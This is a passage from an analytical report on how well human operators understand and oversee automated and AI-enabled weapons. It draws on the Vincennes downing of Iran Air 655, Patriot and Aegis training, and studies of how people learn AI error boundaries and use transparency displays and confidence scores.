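On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system linked a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Technicians used its tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes after takeoff almost second by second. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the tapes with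 what the crew remembered.

| Time (GMT) | Aegis data | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending civilian-type code 6760 | Label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | Report a military code and an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | Warn it by radio; the captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | Soon afterwards report that it is descending |
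| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | Fire two missiles |

The crew made two main errors, of different kinds. The first was attributing the military code to the airliner. Aegis never linked the two, but a sailor saw the code on a separate device for querying aircraft, after selecting the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the device kept receiving signals from the original distance until someone adjusted it by hand, and he did not do so for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so he may well have picked up the code from a military aircraft parked at the airport.

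That was a gap in understanding, or at least a lapse in applying what the sailor had learned. The device worked as designed, and someone who remembered how it worked would have distrusted the reading. The investigators recommended making the listening distance follow the selected aircraft and reviewing how the Navy trained operators to use the device.

The second error had little to do with understanding Aegis. The petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending while his console showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence could have checked his own console but passed the report on without looking. The large shared screens could not show altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the petty officer to fit what he saw to the F-14 he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also thought he might have read out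 the shrinking distance and others might have mistaken it for altitude, but they never fully explained the error.

USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its crew read the aircraft's civilian-type code and saw that it was climbing. Two of them took it for a scheduled flight, and the captain judged it no threat. The Sides had an easier task, since it was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Even on the Vincennes, one officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this and carried on.

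Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft could also have attacked from its real altitude. The investigators wrote that a captain who relied only on the ship's computer data might not have fired, but they found the actual captain's decision to fire prudent given what his crew had told him.

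The American military was judging itself. Crowe had also repeated the crew's errors in public. He had first said that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, but it was climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Was it the Army's training or the Navy's?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can identify objects automatically, leave the decision to fire to a person, or fire unless a person objects. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy preferred human decisions. Several sailors would help identify a track even when Aegis could do so itself,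 and their training stressed that equipment fails. The study therefore describes Patriot as biased "towards the system" and Aegis "towards the human".

Patriot's crews trusted a machine too much, while the crew of the Vincennes believed one another over correct data. A general instruction to be sceptical of automation would have helped the Tornado but could have made things worse for flight 655. Crews needed appropriate reliance, which means knowing which readings to trust.

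The comparison is weaker evidence about training than it looks, however. Kahn and colleagues quote a Navy manual from 1991, three years after the airliner was shot down, which advises that if time is short and no correct IFF response arrives, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. Much the same reasoning led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. The systems also differ in design. Aegis lets users switch on automatic functions separately, whereas Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. Aegis also recorded a code from the airliner that military aircraft can send too, so Kahn and colleagues are not quite right that it identified the airliner as civilian. Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

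### What carries over to learned components

The three accidents show that engineers can know how a weapon behaves while a trained crew does not, and that people can die as a result. They cannot show how often this happens, because inquiries are held after disasters, and nobody counts the crews who misunderstood a system without causing an accident, or who understood it well and fired wrongly anyway.

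Much of this would also apply to a weapon with a learned component. Patriot's engagement logic came from a system built for skies with less traffic, much as a classifier trained on forest scenes may be used in a desert. Crews will still trust a system because it did well in the last war, and they will still have a minute to decide. An order like "bring your launchers to ready" would be just as dangerous whatever software had chosen the target.

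The older cases probably understate how hard it would be to correct the problem afterwards in a weapon with a learned component. After the Tornado was shot down, investigators could examine the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile and see that they were too broad. An instructor could then warn crews that an aircraft coming in to land with a failed IFF may look like a missile to the system. A learned component has no such list of criteria. Its engineers could replay the sensor data and reproduce the mistake, but they might need many more tests to find the cause, and until then instructors would have little to teach crews.

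A learned recogniser's output would also be harder to check. On the Vincennes, a glance at the measured altitude would have exposed the false report. If a recogniser labels a vehicle "self-propelled gun", the supervisor may have no independent reading to compare with the label, only a video image to interpret in seconds. However, a good recogniser might raise fewer false alarms than Patriot's broad criteria did, which would save lives but also give crews less practice in noticing mistakes.

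ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) argues that brittleness and opacity are "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The Tornado case partly supports this, since the crew had no say in the criteria. The F/A-18 case fits less well, because commanders in the field had themselves devised the combination of automatic mode and standby launchers within days, and no certificate issued before the war would have covered it.

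### Minab

The American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 may belong with these cases, but it cannot serve as evidence yet. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were demanding the results. In September, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) reported an account from officials involved, but PressTV is an Iranian state outlet and the account is not a published finding.

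Without published findings, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone involved misunderstood a piece of software. If the information about the target was wrong, people who fully understood their software might still have struck the school.

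## How well do people learn where an AI system fails?

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how well people learn where a machine goes wrong, mostly in experiments with games and quizzes. People learn when the machine's errors follow a simple, consistent pattern, but they learn much less when the pattern is complicated or the errors are scattered. Machine-learned components often fail in these harder-to-learn ways.

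### What a mental model contains

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, describe a novice who thinks that a computer displays whatever people type and remembers it once they press "save". This mental model is crude, but it lets the novice correctly predict that switching off the computer before saving will lose the work. They call such a model functional, because it lets people use a system without knowing how it works in detail. A structural model also covers how and why the system works.

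*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) focuses on people's knowledge of when a system errs. It treats the error boundary as a function that returns "true" for each input the system handles correctly and "false" for the rest. A person's mental model is a similar function that returns "true" for the inputs on which the person trusts the system. Where the two functions differ, the person either trusts a mistake or rejects a correct answer.

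The person and the machine may have different inputs. Bansal and colleagues mention a doctor who knows that a patient skips medication, a fact missing from the electronic record. Similarly, a drone's recogniser may work from infrared while its operator watches ordinary video. Two vehicles that look identical to the operator may look quite different in infrared, and the recogniser's mistakes will seem random to the operator.

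### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers can ask people to describe the system in interviews or questionnaires, or to think aloud as they use it. They can also ask for predictions. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly and colleagues had participants predict an AI agent's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and paid them according to how close they came. Researchers can also observe when people accept the system's output and when they override it.

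An operator may tell an interviewer that a recogniser does badly at dusk, then fail to notice that dusk has begun. Another may override it at the right moments on a hunch they can't explain. The first would score higher on a questionnaire, although the second is better at catching the recogniser's failures.

*From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment in which 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI writing assistant that occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. The researchers gave them different descriptions of the assistant beforehand. People who received a structural description understood the system better, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They also found the assistant more usable, so perhaps understanding it made them less watchful.

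Whether people override an AI also depends on the penalties they expect. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who may face a penalty for visibly relying on an AI. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and the worker dislikes the penalty as much as losing ten percentage points of accuracy. The worker will then keep any answer they are more than 70% sure of, even though following the AI would be more accurate whenever they are less than 80% sure. In an army that reprimanded people for aborting strikes, operators would presumably follow the AI too often. In both cases, people's behaviour would be a poor guide to what they believed about the AI.

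Counting how often people accept an AI's output shows very little about whether they know where it fails. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. If they reject exactly the wrong answers, together they can get everything right. If they reject only correct answers, they get just a third right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) counts reliance only where the human's and the AI's recommendations differ, since someone who already agreed with the AI may not have relied on it.

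Researchers have not settled on a standard method. Sanchez and colleagues reviewed 88 empirical studies in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) and found that researchers chose methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on theory. This makes it hard to compare results across studies.

### When to accept the machine's answer

If all mistakes are equally bad, a person should accept the machine's output on an input *x* when

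P(machine is right | *x*) > P(person is right | *x*)

and otherwise trust his or her own judgement. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this strategy-graded reliance, because it judges people by whether they followed the better policy. Outcome-graded reliance judges them by whether the particular answer they accepted was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition closer to the latter, the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act accordingly.

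The hypothetical snowfield drone shows why operators need more than an average to apply the rule. Its classifier was right 97% of the time in desert and 77% in snow, but the manual gave only the overall figure of 95%. Suppose the operator, judging from the video alone, is right 90% of the time in either place. Since 95% is more than 90%, an operator who knows only the average will accept every label, even in snow, where the operator's own judgment is more accurate.

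| What the operator knows | What the operator does | Accuracy in desert | Accuracy in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average | Accepts every label | 97% | 77% |
| Both figures | Accepts in desert, overrides in snow | 97% | 90% |

On the snowfield, accuracy is 13 percentage points lower when operators don't know the second figure. But over the developers' mixture of nine parts desert to one part snow, knowing it raises accuracy only from 95% to 96.3%. An army that looked only at overall results might decide that teaching operators about snow was barely worth the effort.

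The operator who overrides the system in snow will sometimes replace a correct label with a wrong one. Overriding is still the right strategy, because the operator has no better information, but grading by outcome counts each of these cases as a failure.

The rule also requires people to know how accurate they are themselves, which is hard to judge. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimates a person's chance of being right on a new case from how that person would probably do on similar cases with known answers. An army could make similar estimates from recorded video if it had footage from enough different conditions.

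Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a further reason to distrust averages. His paper is an economic model and not an experiment. In its simplest illustration, a bridge alternates between safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre ones. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans and so experiences an average of

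0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

The pylons stand for tasks the AI can do, and the spans for the gaps between them. Testers who count every gap equally will underestimate the share of time users spend in the wide ones. If engineers double the number of pylons, the spans halve to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the walk. A more accurate recogniser could likewise keep surprising its operator in the same sorts of places, only less often.

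### Marvin and the factory line

Bansal and colleagues built a game to find out what makes an error boundary easy to learn. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes moved along a factory line, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to treat each as defective. Workers recruited online could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button that supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when

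4*p* > 16(1 − *p*), or *p* > 80%

The researchers chose the defective objects at random, so workers couldn't identify them by looking. They could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Each version of the game had 25 workers, and the analysis excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That is a reasonable precaution with online workers, but it may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn, so the results may slightly overstate how well people learn.

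On average, the workers learned where the AI system, Marvin, failed. One worker had a version that was wrong about all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost more money on small blue ones. For a while the worker overrode Marvin on the blue ones and forgot about the red. By about the 45th object, the worker had realised that colour didn't matter, and made almost no mistakes from then on.

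Workers scored higher when one combination of features, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's errors than when two were needed, although a programmer could write either rule in one line. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

The clearest result concerned the consistency of Marvin's errors. In some versions Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted the pattern, and in others about only 85% or 70% of them. In one version it was also wrong about 15% of the other objects. The average earnings in this table follow from the payoffs.

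| Marvin's errors on objects that fit the pattern | Errors on all other objects | Average earned by accepting Marvin on the others | What workers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Nearly all came to choose correctly |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved steadily |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved, but many distrusted Marvin when it was right |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Stayed close to 50% correct choices |

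The last row suggests that people hardly learn a boundary when errors fall on both sides of it. The payoffs may explain part of this, because accepting Marvin's answer on the other objects in that version earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). A cautious worker could press the button every time and lose almost nothing. Bansal and colleagues therefore cannot fully separate people who failed to find the pattern from people who saw little reason to use it.

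Even so, this version most resembles a real recogniser. The snowfield drone's classifier is wrong 3% of the time in desert and 23% of the time in snow, so terrain alone doesn't separate its mistakes from its correct labels. Suppose an operator sees ten labels in each place and learns the truth about all twenty. The operator has a 29% chance of seeing at most one mistake in snow and a 26% chance of seeing at least one in desert. Many operators would therefore finish the exercise without learning that the classifier does worse in snow.

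### Explanations and a word game

Kulesza and colleagues studied what people can say about a system after someone has explained it to them. They built a music recommender from the listening habits of about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm. Seventeen volunteers with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had chosen each song.

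The explanations differed in soundness (how truthfully they described the system) and completeness (how much of it they described). The researchers subtracted each participant's incorrect statements from the correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. People who received the most truthful and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores. People who received truthful but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest scores. Completeness seemed to help more than soundness, but each group had only four or five people, so one unusually keen listener could have changed the result.

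The best score was 8.4. At some point, every participant assumed the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although they all had a complete list of its inputs. An operator could easily make the same mistake with a weapon, for instance by assuming that its recogniser takes account of a red cross on a lorry's roof because any soldier would.

The score measured what people said about the system. Kulesza and colleagues did not test whether the high scorers could predict which song it would choose next or which songs it would get wrong.

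In a study by Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020), *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, people played a game in which they guessed a target word from one-word hints given by an AI called WordBot. WordBot could draw on a database with plenty of facts about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". Someone who had read an accurate account of WordBot's design would have expected much better hints, so Gero and colleagues argue that people need to know how a system behaves as well as how it is designed.

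In a preliminary study, 11 people from IBM thought aloud while they played. Some blamed themselves for not understanding WordBot's odd hints and kept justifying useless ones. Others blamed WordBot immediately, even when they had misunderstood a reasonable hint. Seeing the answer after such moments often led people to revise their mental model.

The main study had 89 online players, who each played five or ten rounds and then answered questions about how WordBot worked. The less successful half were more likely to believe that it adjusted its hints to their wrong guesses and remembered earlier rounds. WordBot hardly ever adjusted its hints this way, and it never remembered earlier rounds. Overestimating WordBot may have made these players do worse, or the better players may have been more observant in general. People who played ten rounds understood WordBot no better than those who played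 five.

Practice probably helps only when it shows people the errors they need to learn about. It helped in the factory game, where Marvin's workers saw dozens of objects and learned after each one whether Marvin had been right. But five extra rounds with WordBot gave people little evidence about its memory.

### Predicting the errors of newer systems

Researchers have since studied language models and other systems whose failures are harder to describe than "small circles". In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked whether they had changed their minds. They collected 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen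 pairs of questions, people did not change their minds.

When people do generalise, a more capable system can mislead them more. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard problem may trust it with all three subjects. If the questions divide equally among them, it will get a third wrong. The user trusts the weaker model only with arithmetic, so it gets every question it is given right. In their data, when mistakes had serious consequences, larger models did worse than smaller ones on the questions people would have given them. The models they tested are now old, but people's habits of generalising have probably changed less than the models have.

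In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are especially wary of a machine that fails at easy things. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiment on 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complicated. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, and would earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

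People bid less after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted themselves as well as the tool, but they still cut their bids by only 6 cents. Someone who didn't mind risk and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the observed rate would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20.

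*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with a modern system that is most like the factory game. In it, 45 online workers listened to French speech with a machine translation into English and decided which sentences to send to a professional translator. A computer program then answered a question using the final text. Workers earned points if the program answered correctly but lost some for each sentence they sent, so they did best by sending only the sentence whose mistranslation affected the answer.

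Over 16 passages, people with fluent or intermediate French got better at this, but those with only basic French did not and tended to send more and more sentences to avoid penalties. People seem to need some way of checking the machine's work themselves to learn where it fails. Soldiers who can tell a self-propelled gun from a lorry in poor video may therefore learn a recogniser's weaknesses much faster than those who can't, even if both take the same course on the recogniser.

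Workers mostly noticed surface errors, such as incomplete or unnatural sentences. They had most difficulty with errors related to the topic, although the system did worse on sport than on science. A recogniser in a weapon may provide no surface clue, since the label "self-propelled gun" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Its operator would have to learn how errors depend on background conditions such as snow or dusk, which is the kind of pattern these workers found hardest. Han and colleagues also chose the passages so that 11 of the 16 contained a serious error. A system that failed that often would not be in service, and users of a system that rarely fails have far fewer chances to learn.

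Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, compared two ways of measuring what people had learned. In an earlier experiment, teaching people where a language model tends to fail did not increase the number of test questions they answered correctly with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues pointed out that people might know when not to trust the model and still be unable to answer the question themselves. They therefore repeated the experiment but asked people only whether they would use the model for each question.

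By this measure, 18 of the 20 participants improved, and the average improvement was large. However, the participants saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and the study had no comparison group that did not get the lesson, so some may have improved only because they thought more about the questions the second time.

Some results were much worse than the average. Participants' accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. The researchers think people applied descriptions of the model's weaknesses to questions they didn't fit. Operators warned that a system fails in snow could similarly misapply the warning to pale gravel.

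These studies usefully extend the factory game, but they aren't replications because their tasks and measures differ too much. *Navigating AI Errors*, a human factors conference paper from July 2026, still noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI errors. The finding that simple and consistent boundaries are easier to learn is very plausible, but it rests on fewer experiments than one would like when applying it to a weapon.

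### Why learned errors are hard to anticipate

People usually predict a colleague's mistakes by asking what they would find difficult themselves. This works badly for machine-learning components. Anthis and colleagues mention AI systems that could summarise vast amounts of text but failed to count the letters in common words. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, AI had passed human experts on many well-defined tasks by July 2026, but its abilities remained uneven. An operator who expects the recogniser to struggle where a human would will worry about a gun under camouflage netting but not about an ordinary lorry in low sun, even though the recogniser may misidentify the lorry.

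A machine can be unlike a human and still be easy to predict. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, and which people rely on without hesitation. Its limits are simple, and everyone knows them. A learned component, however, can have strange limits that nobody has managed to describe.

Its output can also change because of very small differences in the input. Gans notes that language models may answer one prompt correctly and then fail confidently on another that looks almost the same. A simplified recogniser shows how this can happen with images. Suppose that it adds up 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, giving each a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and chooses its label according to the total. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, the total changes by

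10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

No pixel has changed enough for a person to notice, but together the changes may be enough to make the recogniser classify a lorry as a gun. Real networks are more complicated, and ordinary dust or haze won't line up so neatly with the weights, but an enemy who had studied the recogniser could try to produce changes that do.

A display of the recogniser's confidence might seem to solve the problem, but confidence can be high on things the recogniser has never seen. Many classifiers calculate a score for each label they know and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the labels are "gun", "tank" and "lorry" and a combine harvester happens to score 6, 1 and 0, the usual formula gives

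e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 99%

for "gun". The percentage depends only on how far "gun" is ahead of the other two labels. It does not measure how much the harvester resembles anything in the training data, and there is no label for "none of these". Designers can add one, or a separate check for unfamiliar objects, but then the operator has to learn where that check fails too.

Swarms are even harder to learn because the drones affect one another. An operator who has learned exactly when one drone errs still has much to learn about a swarm of forty, which contains 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2). In the factory game, extra features made Marvin's errors harder to learn, and in a swarm the position and behaviour of every other drone is in effect another feature. Nobody has shown that this result extends to swarms, but it would be surprising if forty interacting drones were easier to learn than one.

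Even if an operator has learned where an AI system fails, an update may change where it fails. Bansal and colleagues report from related work that people can do worse with an updated, more accurate AI if it makes new mistakes on inputs where they had learned to trust it.

### From online workers to soldiers

The participants in these experiments were mostly online workers, along with some IBM staff, local volunteers, and doctoral students and their friends. Soldiers differ from these participants in ways that could make them better or worse at learning where an AI system fails.

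Soldiers have more time to learn than the participants in most of the experiments, which lasted an hour or two at most, while a crew may work with one system for years. Soldiers can also bring knowledge of vehicles and terrain, which probably helps just as knowing French helped Han and colleagues' workers. And they have more reason to take the task seriously than someone earning a few cents per answer. Stringham and colleagues first tried using online workers, but gave up on them after some wrote nonsense and others misunderstood the instructions.

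On the other hand, learning was easier in the experiments than it would be in war. Workers using Marvin learned within seconds whether they had been right, but an operator may never find out what a missile hit. Marvin also failed often enough for people to notice a pattern, and nobody was trying to deceive it. Workers could press a "compute" button that always gave the right answer, whereas an operator who distrusts a recogniser can only look at the video, wait or call off the strike, and each of these has drawbacks.

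The experiment closest to a military task used a computer combat game. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a report on an explainable AI research programme, describes how researchers planted faults in an AI that commanded units called Marines. One fault made the AI stop fighting whenever it had an odd number of Marines and an enemy was in the bottom left of the map. People with better mental models of the AI were better at choosing when to use it. Some also worked around its faults, for example by luring enemies out of that corner before switching it on.

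This is encouraging, because it shows that people who understand a weakness can do more than switch the machine off. But the planted faults were exact rules, like Marvin's small circles, and people learn that kind of fault best.

Hawley's evidence on Patriot crews comes from real soldiers, but not from experiments that varied the error boundary. The general finding that people learn simple, consistent errors more easily than scattered ones probably applies to soldiers too, because it depends on how much evidence a learner needs. The percentages are much less likely to carry over. An army would have to test its own operators on a particular weapon to find out how many of them could recognise the conditions in which it fails.

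## Which interface designs help operators see what a system can and cannot do?

In the factory game and the combat game, people learned a system's weaknesses by watching it fail. An operator can hardly learn about a weapon that way during an attack, so designers try to put some of what operators need to know on the screen. In experiments, these displays have worked best when they gave people something they could check for themselves. Several popular designs have mainly made people like a system more or agree with it more often.

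In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR report based partly on interviews with specialists, Puscas (2022) recommends that designers start from what operators need to know, work out how to present it, and keep testing the result on the people who will use it. Puscas says operators should be able to observe the system's state, anticipate its behaviour and influence what it does. As systems become more autonomous, the interface should also show which mode the system is in and when it is near the limits of what it can handle.

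A mode display might have saved the F/A-18 in 2003 by showing the tactical director that "ready" amounted to permission to fire. A learned component's limits are much harder to display, because nobody has a complete list of them.

National rules and the Geneva drafts call for understandable interfaces, but Puscas worries that people will take "understandable" to mean "simple". A simple screen may only hide a complicated system. Puscas also blames a poor display for the belief on the Vincennes that the airliner was descending. This is only partly fair, because the petty officer's own console showed it climbing, but everyone else could have caught the mistake if a large shared screen had displayed the altitude.

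### Feeling, predicting and deciding

A display can make users feel that they understand a system, help them predict what it will do, or help them make better decisions with it. Experiments have found each of these effects without the others, though people often take an improvement in one as evidence of the others.

An army that buys a weapon will probably hear most about whether operators feel they understand it, because questionnaires are easy to run and soldiers who like a display will say so. But the law requires that users be able to foresee what the weapon will strike before they activate it, and that an operator who can still stop the attack decide when to do so.

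### Showing what the system is doing and why

Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposed a model of what a display should contain. It builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory that people become aware of a situation by perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The model has three levels:

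1. The system's goal, its current state and the action it proposes.
2. The reasons for that action, including constraints and risks.
3. The expected outcome, the chance of success and what is uncertain.

The hypothetical munition that searches farmland for self-propelled guns could show "diving on object at road junction" at the first level, "tracks, long barrel" at the second, and "impact in 12 seconds, light poor" at the third.

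Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested such displays in a simulation. Participants acted as operators of several unmanned vehicles and chose between two mission plans. A software agent recommended one of the plans and was sometimes wrong. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports how often participants chose correctly. The figures in the first row are calculated from the increases given in that review.

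| What the display showed | Accepted the agent's plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% |
| The plan and the reasons | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasons and what was uncertain | 89% | 81% |

These improvements are large, and people did not decide more slowly or report a higher workload. The uncertainty information hardly affected how often they accepted good plans, but it helped them a lot with bad ones.

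Whether the operator adds anything to the agent also depends on how reliable the agent is. If it is right with probability *p*, someone with the fullest display chooses correctly with probability

0.89*p* + 0.81(1 − *p*)

and someone who always accepts the recommendation does so with probability *p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 88%. With a more reliable agent, a person who accepted everything would be right more often than one who used the best display, at least if the rates in the table stayed the same. With only the plan on the screen, the same point comes at about 70%. For a weapon this comparison is too simple, because accepting a wrong target can kill civilians while rejecting a right one usually means only that the target survives.

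Other experiments had mixed results. Bhaskara describes a study by Julia Wright and colleagues in which an agent suggested route changes for a convoy. People wrongly accepted suggestions less often when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. This benefit disappeared when the display also stated how long ago the report had arrived, even though commanders badly need that information. The researchers thought the extra line had created ambiguity. In another experiment, people understood a robotic squad member best when the display included its predicted outcomes but no information about uncertainty. Bhaskara concluded that it was still unclear how much information operators should get, or what type.

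Newer work is, on the whole, more favourable to transparency. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment on managing uninhabited vehicles, people with the more transparent display made more accurate choices, reached correct decisions faster and reported less workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) describes similar benefits in earlier research, but also mentions studies in which transparency had no benefit or made people use automation less accurately because they became more inclined to agree with it.

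Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), tested the effect of extra information separately from the effect of a recommendation. With the most information, people decided faster, reported lower workload and trusted the system more. But the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected it to help more without one. This is discouraging for operators who have to judge a target independently of the machine.

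Most of these tasks also differ from recognising a target. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), for example, 73 undergraduates chose the better of two vehicles for each of 150 missions. The reasons shown in such a task are facts about speed, fuel or distance. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the supporting information was always accurate even when the recommendation was wrong, so people could use it to find the mistake. A learned recogniser that mistakes a lorry for a gun may also give a wrong reason, such as reporting a ladder as a long barrel.

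Bhaskara adds that the early studies did not test whether the displays improved participants' mental models of the system. The studies show that people can make better decisions with a good display, but not that they could have predicted the system's behaviour beforehand.

### Confidence scores

A simpler option is to show a confidence score. The score is calibrated if about 87% of the outputs marked "87%" are right, and likewise for other values. Neural networks often produce uncalibrated scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had to correct theirs by comparing scores with actual results on separate data and replacing each score with how often outputs with that score were right.

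Puscas gives the example of a message telling an operator that there is an 87% probability that an object is a legitimate target, and asks whether that is enough to attack, what the other 13% means, and whether the screen should say "87% certain" or "13% uncertain".

If the score is calibrated, the 13% means that about 13 of every 100 such objects are something else, but it doesn't show what they are. An interface designer can't settle whether that is acceptable, because it depends on the legal standard of doubt and on who might be hurt. The message also goes beyond what a recogniser can estimate, which is at most how likely an object is to be a self-propelled gun. Even a correctly identified gun may no longer be lawful to attack if its crew is climbing out with their hands up.

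Calibration also holds only in conditions like those of the test. Suppose the snowfield drone displayed "95%" next to every label. The score would be calibrated over the developers' 1,000 test images, where 95% of the labels were right, but in snow only 77% would be right. Even in desert, the score would be of little use because the operator couldn't tell from it which labels to doubt. A useful score has to be low for labels that are likely to be wrong and stay accurate where the weapon is flying.

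The experimental evidence on showing people an AI's confidence is mixed. Bansal and colleagues asked people whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82% of the time, the AI was right 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89%. However, no group saw the recommendation without the confidence score, so the score may have contributed little. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, which tested confidence information separately from the transparency of the display, telling people whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not make their choices more accurate.

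Uncertainty information did help in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, possibly because their display specified what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. An operator can look at the fog and consider its effect, but a label like "somewhat confident" gives them nothing to examine. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in other ways, but it would be easy to test with a recogniser.

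### Explanations of single outputs

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured feelings, predictions and decisions in the same experiment. They asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw how the model worked and others saw only its output. The simplest version was a formula with two variables:

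price = a constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

The researchers recruited 3,800 people across four experiments. They showed everyone the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so that only the presentation of the model differed.

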